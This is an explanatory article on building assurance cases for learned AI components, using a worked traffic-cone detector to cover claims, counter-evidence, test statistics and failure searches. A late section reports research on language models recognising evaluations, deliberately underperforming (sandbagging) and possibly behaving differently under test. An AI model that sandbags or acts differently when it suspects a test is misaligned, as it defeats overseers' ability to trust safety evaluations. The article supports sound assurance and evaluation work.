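# Recording evidence for and against trust in AI components in assurance cases

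## What an assurance case is and why it needs evidence on both sides

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or one of its parts has a property people depend on, such as safety, security or reliability. Engineers usually call an assurance case for safety a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one. A written case lets people outside the development team check why the developers believe the system is fit for use and find any weak step in the reasoning.

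Engineers now also write assurance cases for AI components, which are parts of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Such a component works in some situations and fails in others, often with no obvious boundary between them. A reader who sees only the passed tests cannot tell where that boundary is. So the engineers also have to record the failures and the situations nobody has tested.

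### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The usual definitions come from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Its first part, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines an assurance case as an auditable document or other artefact that uses tangible evidence to make a "convincing and sound argument" for a claim in a stated context.

"Sound" is used here in its logical sense. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever all its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A sound argument therefore cannot have a false conclusion. The 2019 definition, reproduced in the UK Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), required only a reasoned artefact that "supports the contention" that the claim holds, and an artefact can do that even if the claim turns out to be false.

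A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. It specifies limits on the property's values and their uncertainty, and the period and conditions in which those limits apply. "The detector is safe" is not a claim in this sense, because nobody could say what observation would make it false.

Evidence is the data at the bottom of the case: results of tests and simulations, inspections, audits. The argument explains why that data bears on the claim. It also relies on assumptions, statements that its authors take as true without arguing for them. (The standard has a formal entry only for the "basic assumption", one that many cases in a field share, like an axiom.)

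The second part of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers how these pieces fit together. Each claim has beneath it a piece of evidence, an inference from further claims that need their own support, or a placeholder for an argument still to come. Together they form a tree with one main claim at the top.

### A detector of traffic cones

Consider an automated car with a learned detector of traffic cones. Where a highway runs through a construction zone, cones mark off the closed lane, and a car that misses them may drive into a work crew. The example is invented, but it follows the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues work through. Its developers make this claim:

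> In construction zones on divided highways, in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, and at speeds up to 80 km/h, the detector reports a standing traffic cone on the car's planned path in at least 95% of the camera frames in which the cone is within 100 metres.

The conditions in the first half of the claim define the operating domain, which is the road type, weather, light and speed for which the developers intend the component. Night driving, snow and city streets are outside this domain, so a missed cone at midnight does not make the claim false. Even if the claim is true, the component may be unsafe at night.

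In words, a three-level case for the detector might look like this:

- **Top:** the claim above.
- **Middle:** the detector reaches 95% in dry daylight; it reaches 95% in light rain; it reaches 95% when a barrier or another cone hides part of the cone.
- **Bottom:** for each of these sub-claims, a report of the detector's results on recorded drives that the developers kept out of the training data.

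The problem is likely to be in a step between levels. "Dry daylight" includes both noon and the half hour before sunset, when the sun is just above the road and shines straight into the lens. If all the test drives took place around midday, every report at the bottom could be accurate and the claims above could still be false.

The case also includes the assumptions that the lens is clean, the car keeps to 80 km/h in construction zones, and road crews put out ordinary orange cones.

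### Whose trust, and for which decision

Trust is someone's willingness to rely on the component, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. Either can easily exist without the other. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report for the US nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) complains that most talk of "building trust in" to AI conflates the two.

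Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable when people use it correctly, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. Designers forget the last condition. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its operator to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Tate also points to AI systems for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, then raised costs in clinics without improving detection. By the same reasoning, a cone detector with excellent test scores could still be part of an untrustworthy car if the car hands control to a dozing driver whenever the detector's confidence is low.

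Tate calls a system "assured" only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Applying this definition means asking who has to be confident, how confident they must be given the risks, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. For the cone detector, a test-track manager deciding whether to let the car onto a closed course with foam cones needs far less confidence than a regulator deciding about public roads with crews behind the cones, and a buyer wants to know something else.

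Some things increase trust without changing trustworthiness. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it told the public that the airline's president and the captain's wife were on the first flight. Tate notes that passengers might well take this into account, but a regulator would not.

Trusting a system too little is also a problem. According to Tate, people should rely on a system in the cases where it is trustworthy and not in the others. A single overall verdict isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so people need records of both the system's failures and its successes.

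### The component's case and the car's case

If a car fails to detect a traffic cone, harm results only if the car then steers into the closed lane. Whether it does depends on the brakes, the other sensors and the software that decides what to do. Paterson and colleagues therefore hold that a safety claim about a learned component makes sense only relative to the system around it, and they derive the component's requirements from the top down.

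For the stop-sign detector, the engineers start by asking how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs a car meets in 1,000 miles to get the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, giving the decision software several chances to notice it, so the engineers can work out how many of the frames need a detection. They then use the car's speed and worst-case braking to calculate the distance at which it must detect the sign. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The detector must also report a position within 1.2 metres of the true one and produce false detections in fewer than 1% of frames, because braking for no reason risks a rear-end collision.

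The 100 metres in the cone claim is derived the same way. At 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, a car that slows by 3.5 metres per second every second needs about 71 metres to stop. One second of delay adds 22 metres, for a total of 93. If the car slows by only 2.5 metres per second every second on wet asphalt, the total rises to about 121 metres, and the car cannot stop in time even though the claim about the detector is still true.

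*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how to join such cases. A component's supplier guarantees something on condition that certain assumptions hold. Other components' cases may cover some of these assumptions, and the rest become limits on use. In the paper's example, an infrared camera finds workers by body heat, which works only if the heat shows through their clothing, so the operating company may have to restrict what they wear. For the cone detector, a lens washer with its own case could be responsible for keeping the lens clean. No part of the car can ensure that road crews use orange cones, so that assumption restricts where the car may drive.

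Problems spread along these links in both directions. If the lens washer is unreliable, the detector's test results become much less useful, even though the detector hasn't changed, because results with a clean lens are a poor guide to performance with a muddy one. But a weakness in the detector may be tolerable in the car's case if the car has a guard, a simpler part that recognises when the detector is unreliable and limits the consequences, for instance by slowing the car whenever the sun shines into the lens.

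### Why learned behaviour makes counter-evidence essential

For conventional software, engineers write a detailed specification and check the program against it. In machine learning, as Paterson and colleagues put it, representative data sets take the specification's place. Nobody on the cone project wrote down what a cone looks like from every angle, covered in mud, or lying on its side. According to *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), designers can define the objectives of autonomous systems only partially or implicitly; a person driving from York to London fills in the missing details along the way, and an autonomous system has to do the same. Developers often learn of a requirement through a failure. For example, the cone team may well first ask whether the detector should report cones stacked on the back of a moving maintenance truck when the car brakes hard behind one.

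The failures are also unevenly distributed. Much of what goes wrong with a learned detector is what ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 calls "systematic failure", which consistently occurs under particular conditions. For example, the detector repeatedly misses cones against low sun, whereas a worn relay sticks at random. The conditions may be ones that nobody listed. Adler and Klaes describe mobile robots in an open work yard, whose evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for some type of moving object that the safety engineers never considered. Paterson and colleagues vary six features for the stop-sign detector (rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign), each with three or four settings. Those six features alone give 1,728 combinations.

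A detector can have a good average score and still perform badly in some conditions. If low sun accounts for 3% of the test frames, and the detector finds 40% of the cones in those frames and 98% in the rest, its overall score is 96.3%, which is above the 95% in the claim. But when the car drives west into the evening sun, frame after frame has low sun, and the detector misses most of the cones. The claim is therefore too weak, because it can be read as being about the average. It needs the words "in each condition of light and weather within the operating domain". Paterson and colleagues similarly require their performance figure to hold across the whole range of the features they vary.

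Learned models can be expected to fail sometimes. Adler and Klaes put their misclassification rate on common tasks between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The strictest level in conventional functional-safety standards requires a rate between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Given this gap, an assurance case that records no failures for a learned detector most likely means that nobody searched for them long enough.

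### Counter-evidence, defeaters and gaps

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has no obvious place to record a failure. It defines evidence as "data referred to by an argument that validates the given claim", so evidence is supportive by definition. Its rules on structure also let evidence attach to a claim only as support, and the closest they come to recording doubt is a field for the uncertainty of each item. Yet in the same document, ISO/IEC/IEEE ask people to assess claims in a balanced way and to counter unconscious bias by presenting as much uncertainty as they can consider.

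SCSC are more direct. Their guidance is that authors must not ignore or exclude evidence that goes against a claim. They should amend the argument or the claim until it holds in spite of that evidence, or else change the claim to reflect the new uncertainty. Their glossary entry for counter-evidence is narrower than this advice, since it covers only evidence that tends to refute *other evidence*. The broader sense is the useful one:

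- **Supporting evidence** is a recorded result that makes a claim more credible, such as a set of passed test scenarios.
- **Counter-evidence** is a recorded result that makes a claim less credible, such as a failure that engineers can reproduce.
- A **defeater** is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Counter-evidence can back it, but a reviewer can also raise one with no failure in hand: "all these drives took place around noon".

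Missing evidence is different from evidence of failure. SCSC lists deficiencies "in known performance or in the evidence of performance" among the things a case should communicate, and the cone detector could easily have both. It finds 40% of the cones against low sun, which is a known failure. Nobody has tested it in the deep shadow under a bridge, which also counts as dry daylight on a divided highway.

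Nobody should rely on the detector in either case, but the next steps differ. For low sun, the developers can retrain the detector, take low sun out of the operating domain, or add a guard. More test drives into the sunset would mostly confirm what they already know. For bridges, the next step is to test, because the detector may already work there. If it does, retraining would be wasted effort and a permanent ban on bridges would be unnecessary. Until the results are in, the entry for bridges is what ISO/IEC/IEEE call an undeveloped argument, a placeholder that leaves the claim above it incomplete.

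It is dangerous to treat the blank as a pass. SCSC warn that claims still awaiting evidence can become self-fulfilling prophecies, and want planned tests to be broad enough to turn up counter-evidence. A few drives under wide, well-lit bridges would fill the blank but settle little. Tests under the darkest bridges might show that the detector misses half the cones, which would give the developers a second known failure to deal with.

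## How passed test scenarios become supporting evidence

A single test shows only whether one version of the detector reported one traffic cone on one approach. To use a few thousand such results to support a claim about future driving, engineers have to define the conditions of use, derive scenarios from them, decide what counts as a pass, run the tests, record exactly what they measured, and argue that the results also hold on the road.

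### From the operating domain to a test result

The operating domain in the cone claim is too coarse for testing. To build tests, the engineers need to list what varies within the domain, such as the height of the sun or the dirt on the cones, and estimate how often each variant occurs.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, models how likely different operating conditions are for obstacle detection on railway lines. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured catalogue of the things in the domain with their properties and relations, and attaches probabilities to the options in it. The engineers supply only overall frequencies and rules for dependencies, such as that it is usually warmer in summer than in winter. Algorithms then calculate the probability of each combination, so that the team can draw test cases in proportion to those probabilities.

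For the cone detector, one draw might be a dry September evening with the sun ten degrees above the road, a cone half hidden by a barrier, and the car doing 80 km/h. The team films or simulates that approach as one scenario.

The team should set the pass criterion before it sees any results. At 80 km/h the car covers the last 100 metres in 4.5 seconds, during which a camera taking ten frames a second records 45 frames. If the team applies the claim's 95% to each approach, a scenario passes with at most two missed frames. This is stricter than applying it to the average over all frames, and it gives a failure rate, which is the share of approaches on which the detector falls below 95%. Suppose the car's safety case needs this rate to be at most 0.001, or one approach in a thousand.

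Testing also requires a way to decide whether each detection is correct, which software testers call a test oracle. Here, the oracle usually compares the detections with boxes that people have drawn around the cones.

After the run, the team can write that version 4.2 passed all 3,000 approaches drawn from the team's model of the operating domain, but the run did not measure reliability.

### Passing the tests and being reliable

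Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through this difference with an example from the nuclear industry in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter reasoning in assurance cases. An analyst has a report of random tests that follow the operational profile, the mix of demands the system will meet in use. In the first draft of the case, the analyst attaches the report directly to the claim that, with some level of confidence, the system's probability of failure on demand is below some figure.

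This one step both extracts facts from a report and interprets them using a statistical theory whose assumptions may not hold. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore split it in two. The report now supports only the claim "passed N tests". A separate step goes from that claim to a claim about reliability. This second step also depends on the claim that the statistical model is valid and the analyst has applied it correctly, which needs its own evidence.

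Bloomfield and Rushby next ask whether "passed N tests" could be just as true of an unreliable system. It could, because nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored. A cone detector that fails on one approach in a hundred will reach 3,000 passes after about 3,030 scenarios. They therefore narrow the claim to N successive failure-free demands "and no other failures". Without the last four words, the cone team could restart its count after every failure, and a detector with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 would produce an unbroken run of 3,000 after about 19,000 scenarios on average.

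The next doubts are whether the test oracle and procedure were sound, and whether the team tested the software that will go into the car. To leave no gaps, the argument also needs a claim that these are the only threats to the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give the hypothetical example of an oracle that its developers validated extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation doesn't show how the oracle performs on the changed ones. The cone team would have this problem if it had checked its labellers' work carefully last year and had since decided that half-hidden cones count too.

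### The arithmetic

Suppose that the scenarios are independent and representative, and that the detector fails on a share *p* of them. The chance of 3,000 passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)^3000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.001. A detector with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000, so 0.001 is the 95% upper confidence bound on *p*. As a rule of thumb, this bound is 3/*n* after *n* passes and no failures.

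If one scenario fails, the team has to add the chance of exactly one failure, 3000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^2999, to the chance of none. The sum is 5% when *p* is about 0.0016. To lower the bound back to 0.001, the team needs about 4,740 scenarios in total, with no further failures.

| Failures | 95% upper bound after 3,000 scenarios | Scenarios needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | about 3,000 |
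| 1 | 0.0016 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | about 7,750 |

After one failure, the observed rate is only 0.0003, well within the requirement, but the test no longer supports the claim at 95% confidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about showing that a failure rate is too high. It notes that an estimated rate of 0.003 does not show how confidently one can conclude that the true rate exceeds 0.001. If the estimate comes from three failures in 1,000 runs, a program with a true rate of exactly 0.001 would fail at least that many times in about 8% of such tests. If it comes from 300 failures in 100,000 runs, there is no real doubt that the true rate exceeds 0.001.

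Real test results can be close to the required threshold. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, report test results for a learned cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. That rate would exceed a requirement of 95%, but the 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 94.9%, even if every cone counts as an independent trial.

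A team that stops at 3,000 scenarios if all pass, but continues to 4,740 if there has been one failure, gives a borderline detector two chances to pass. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.001 then passes about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of scenarios in advance, or by using a method like the one in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, whose intervals keep their stated confidence no matter when the tester stops.

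### Correlated scenarios and reused ones

Suppose the 3,000 scenarios come from 30 drives with 100 cones each. The sun, the lens and the make of cone stay the same during each drive. If the detector tends to pass or fail a whole drive, the team has only about 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to one in ten.

Most cases are somewhere in between. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use two unknowns: the probability that a run of the software fails, and the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. For example, a cone detector that fails on 1% of approaches overall, ten times the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of passing 3,000 approaches in a row if each failure has a 95% chance of being followed by another. If failures were independent, the chance would be practically zero.

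The same two researchers conclude in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". They instead include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation and derive a conservative bound. This lowers the confidence the tests can support, but the cone team can also make the scenarios less dependent on each other by spreading them over many more drives.

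Reuse breaks the arithmetic in a different way. Say the detector fails eleven scenarios, the team retrains it on those eleven, and it then passes all 3,000. The second result shows that the retraining worked on those scenarios. It puts no bound on the failure rate elsewhere, because the team has fitted the detector to the test. The old set is still handy for checking that a known failure hasn't come back, but for a new bound the team needs about 3,000 fresh scenarios. (The figure of 4,740 applies only if the team leaves the detector alone after the failure.)

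Choosing a version by its test results weakens the evidence in a similar way, even if nobody trains on the test data. If a team builds twenty versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.001, and tests each on its own 3,000 fresh scenarios, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes them all. A report on only that version would look exactly like a report on a detector that passed at the first attempt, so the team has to say how many versions it tried.

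### Coverage and representativeness

Wiesbrock uses a toy example to show how two competent testers can contradict each other about the same system. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have calculated this by reweighting their results, but only if they knew the ratio.

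For a cone detector, the equivalent of that ratio is how often each combination of light, weather and road layout occurs in construction zones, which somebody has to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the bound is wrong too, however many scenarios the team runs.

Scenario coverage measures how many of the listed conditions, or combinations of conditions, the tests include. A team could run one scenario for each of the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues and report full coverage. The results would be a poor basis for a failure rate, because a damaged sign in fog would count as much as a clean sign at noon. Wiesbrock makes this objection to combinatorial testing, which picks a small set of cases to cover many combinations. Other coverage measures apply to the inside of a neural network, such as the share of its neurons that the tests activate. Wiesbrock accepts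 that these measures can point to systematic errors, but not that they show the network is fit for its purpose.

But a purely proportional sample can contain too few rare scenarios to support a claim about them. If one approach in a thousand passes under a dark bridge, 3,000 proportional scenarios include about three bridges. Even if the component passes all three, the upper bound on its failure rate under bridges is 63%. The overall bound of 0.001 may still be correct because bridges are so rare, but it doesn't show that a road crew working under one is safe.

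The team needs a proportional sample to estimate the overall rate and extra scenarios to cover the rare conditions, and it mustn't simply pool the two. *CUBICS* (2026), a framework for estimating the performance of learned components, keeps the evidence for each situation separate, so engineers can see which situations have plenty of data and which still have high uncertainty.

Showing a failure rate below 0.001 separately in each of 1,728 combinations would take more than five million clean scenarios, which is more than anyone can run. Engineers eventually have to assume that the detector behaves much the same across a group of conditions, and pool the evidence from those conditions. Wiesbrock calls this assumption a uniformity hypothesis and uses it to decide when to stop subdividing the domain. A single cluster of failures inside a supposedly uniform group is enough to refute it.

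### Adding label errors and use outside the domain

Even when a test is fresh and representative, some of the labels are wrong and some cars will leave the operating domain. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, object that safety arguments usually address such problems only in words, if at all. They include both problems in the calculation instead.

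Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The target is a probability of at most 0.002 that it misses a sign without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence. The test set has 100,000 images with stop signs. With perfect data and no use outside Germany, the component must miss fewer than 149 of them. (A rate of 0.002 would be 200 misses. The difference is the price of the confidence.)

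In practice a car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the component fails there every time. They make an equally pessimistic assumption about labels: every wrong label hides a real miss. Together these give:

> *p* ≤ (*t* + *l*) × (1 − *o*) + *o*

Here *p* is the probability of an unsafe miss, *t* is the upper bound from the test, *l* is the share of wrong labels, and *o* is the probability that the component is outside its scope. Kläs and colleagues set *l* at 0.001 and *o* at 0.0005. To keep *p* at 0.002, *t* can then be at most 0.0005, which reduces the permitted number of misses from 148 to about 25.

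The formula also shows when more testing is a waste of money. With these values, a component that missed nothing would still have a bound of about 0.0015, three quarters of the target. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, no test result could meet the target, and the team would do better to spend the money on relabelling.

Detection during use can win back some of the lost ground:

> *p* ≤ (*t* + *l*) × (1 − *o* − *d*) + *o* × (1 − *e*)

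The new term *d* is the share of misses that the component flags as doubtful, which lets a guard elsewhere in the car react. The other new term, *e*, is the share of out-of-scope uses that the component detects. In the example, the component flags 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a *d* of only 0.30 at the required confidence. Satellite positioning recognises 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the out-of-scope uses, so *e* is 0.495. With these terms, the limit on *t* rises from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

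Kläs and colleagues are wary of taking credit for more sophisticated out-of-scope detectors, such as those that compare new images statistically with the test images. Measuring how well these work would require a representative sample of everything outside the domain, which nobody has. They recommend using such detectors but leaving them out of the calculation.

The formula's inputs vary in quality. The test bound comes from counting, while *o* comes from fleet records and expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues also require that the developers haven't used the data before, that it is representative, and that its labels are right, but they quantify only the last condition. Herd and Heinemann handle the same problem more crudely. The counts for their cone detector yield an uncertainty of only 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they raise by hand because a large sample doesn't make up for limited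 knowledge of the dataset's quality. Both approaches need judgement, but Kläs and colleagues make it easier to see how much the result depends on each guess.

### Very low failure rates

The number of scenarios needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate to be shown. Showing a rate below one in 100,000, the most demanding end of the range for the strictest level of conventional functional safety, requires 300,000 scenarios without a failure. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, requires 300 million miles without a death. Strictly speaking, a software update during testing restarts the count.

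Some statistical methods require far more scenarios. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), on learned components in aircraft, calculates the test set size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can be from the true one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) also uses the inequality, but warns that it may drastically overestimate the failure probability and lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For 3,000 passes and no failures, the inequality gives a bound of 0.022, more than twenty times the exact figure. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million scenarios with no failures.

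Simulation makes it easier to run many scenarios. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible if the tests are automatic or engineers have high confidence in the simulation's realism. It describes this as less likely for cars, because they interact continuously with such varied surroundings. The value of simulated approaches as evidence, however many are run, also depends on how realistically the simulation reproduces conditions such as low sun.

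The other option is to combine the test results with prior evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state what they have reason to believe about the failure rate before testing, take the most pessimistic probability distribution that fits this belief, and update it with the test results. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, this can reduce the testing a car needs to a feasible amount if the assessors already have fairly high confidence in the car. That confidence has to come from evidence other than the tests, such as analysis of the design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the published methods of this kind were for conventional systems, such as nuclear protection systems, and assumed tests without any failures. Because AI systems do fail in operation, the paper extends the method to records that include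 failures.

### Language models that recognise tests

Language models make several of these steps harder. There is often no agreed right answer to use as the pass criterion. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that evaluators often argue instead that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. A language model may also be able to tell a test from real use, which is a more awkward problem.

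*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models by showing each one transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These figures come from asking the models directly, so they don't show how often a model raises the question unprompted.

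A model's written output does not reliably show what it has recognised. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of all six open models they examined distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had made this distinction.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. OpenAI reports that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are in a test, and another by Nayan and colleagues that recognising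 a test and acting on it are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't show that the result is false. A gap in behaviour could mean that the model is scheming, but *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, that models act out what they think the researchers expect.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, matters when developers claim that a model *cannot* do something, such as help with a cyberattack. The evidence for such a claim is that the model failed at the relevant tasks, and a model that deliberately fails will produce the same evidence. Researchers have shown that models can underperform selectively when instructed to. Reports differ on whether they do it unprompted. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which some models did.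 The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems. It had not yet found evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

Sandbagging is hard to spot from a model's answers. Psychologists who test for faked memory loss look for scores below chance. Someone who gets only 5% of four-option questions right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this test on small language models told to do badly, and found that they favoured particular answer positions instead. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as one that guesses at random.

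Using a passed test as supporting evidence assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. More tests of the same kind can't support that assumption. If a model recognises the test scenarios and behaves differently as a result, 300,000 passes are no better evidence than 3,000. Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable a test is alongside its result, and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition with and without prompting.

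Developers have already had to decide how much weight to give such results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025). The model had often said that it was being tested, and the set also had the correlation problem, since it consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing by two outside organisations. The UK institute found no sabotage of safety research. In its tests, the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors, but it could pick out the test from a pair of conversations 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the predecessors. The institute published its result with a warning that the model might behave differently in real use. The evaluation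 company Apollo Research also saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model said so often that it was in a test that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

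## Finding and recording where the component cannot be trusted

Tests on scenarios sampled as often as they occur in ordinary driving reveal few failures, and mostly common ones. Engineers have to search deliberately to learn where else the component fails, and how much they can conclude from a failure depends on how they found it.

### Failed scenarios

A failed scenario shows that one version of the component failed once under recorded conditions, but not why it failed or how far the problem extends. If the cone detector misses a muddy cone behind a barrier at dusk, the cause could be the mud, the barrier or the light alone, or all three combined.

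The next step is to test more inputs near the failure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a neural network that predicts a car's stopping distance from the weather. Engineers test it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and rainfall, and find that it is safe at all but three points. Each of those points could be an isolated error or part of a large unsafe region between the test values, and engineers can only find out which by testing more points nearby.

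### Searching for groups of errors

When a detector makes thousands of errors, engineers can use software to look for large groups of errors that share a description, such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person". Researchers call these groups error slices.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test for these searches. They ran four object detectors on more than 12,000 public images and collected the objects the detectors missed or wrongly reported. Three senior researchers studied these errors and defined 21 groups. Annotators then decided which errors belonged to each group. Their work, which included a second task, took 1,500 hours.

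In their own search method, a language model lists conditions that might make detection hard, and more candidates come from descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. "Very distant cars" failed this check, and "cars severely hidden by trees" had too few examples to decide.

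Zhang and colleagues scored each method by taking the ten objects it matched most confidently to each expert-defined group and counting how many belonged there. The average was 73% for their method and 63% for HiBug2, the best earlier one. Their method did better on missed objects (79%) than on false detections (64%). It also produced 102 descriptions, few enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon, and 74% of them were relevant to a real group. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were relevant.

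A team working on cone detection will probably get worse results, because the researchers removed stray errors by replacing the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the 21 groups. The top-ten score also doesn't measure how well a method captures the rest of a group, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a measure calculated over the whole group. More fundamentally, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a search can't reveal failures that the dataset barely contains. If no image shows a cone under a dark bridge, searching the images won't show whether the detector misses cones there.

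### Tests designed to cause failures

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start from the missing data instead. They borrow the idea from conventional software testing that a good test case is likely to reveal a defect. The team chooses a measure of weakness in its test data, such as the combinations of conditions that the data lacks, and adds data to fill the gap. If the component's performance drops, the new data has exposed a problem. The team then repeats the process with a different measure.

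Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recogniser that missed 3.33% of the signs in a German dataset. The dataset had no label for snow. When they added synthetic snow to the images, the recogniser missed 32.6%.

Their other component marks railway tracks in camera images. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but fog wasn't one of the labels. With synthetic fog, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The coverage score was high despite this weakness because it measured only the listed conditions.

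Real snow may look different from snow added by software, and Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data. The 32.6% is therefore a good reason to test in real snow, but it isn't an estimate of the miss rate there. The team also can't include these results in its estimate of the overall failure rate, because it chose the images for their difficulty.

In adversarial testing, the tester calculates a small change to the input that pushes the component towards a wrong answer. Sahu and Carlan used this method to make the recogniser report nonexistent stop signs in 25.8% of the attacked images. Such a failure matters on the road only if the change can occur there. Someone can put a sticker on a sign, but making a calculated change to every pixel would mean tampering with the camera's data.

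Passing an adversarial test is weak evidence too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that people need accurate perception, which is different from resistance to small changes. A detector that always mistakes a toppled cone for litter resists small changes but is still wrong. Similarly, according to the 2021 AMLAS guidance, a proof that a network tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how well it performs in rain.

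Other tools flag inputs that are unlike the training data. The detector may still handle a flagged input correctly, such as an unfamiliar type of cone. It may also fail on familiar inputs, such as scenes in low sun, even if the training data contains many of them. Flagged inputs therefore belong in the record as gaps in the evidence until somebody tests the detector on them.

### Near misses and incidents

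Incidents can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco, incidents that a team counting only collisions would have missed.

A detailed incident record can also show how a failure developed. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser sensor's classification then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the tracking software never established her path. The car might have scored well on a test that only checked whether it detected something in each frame.

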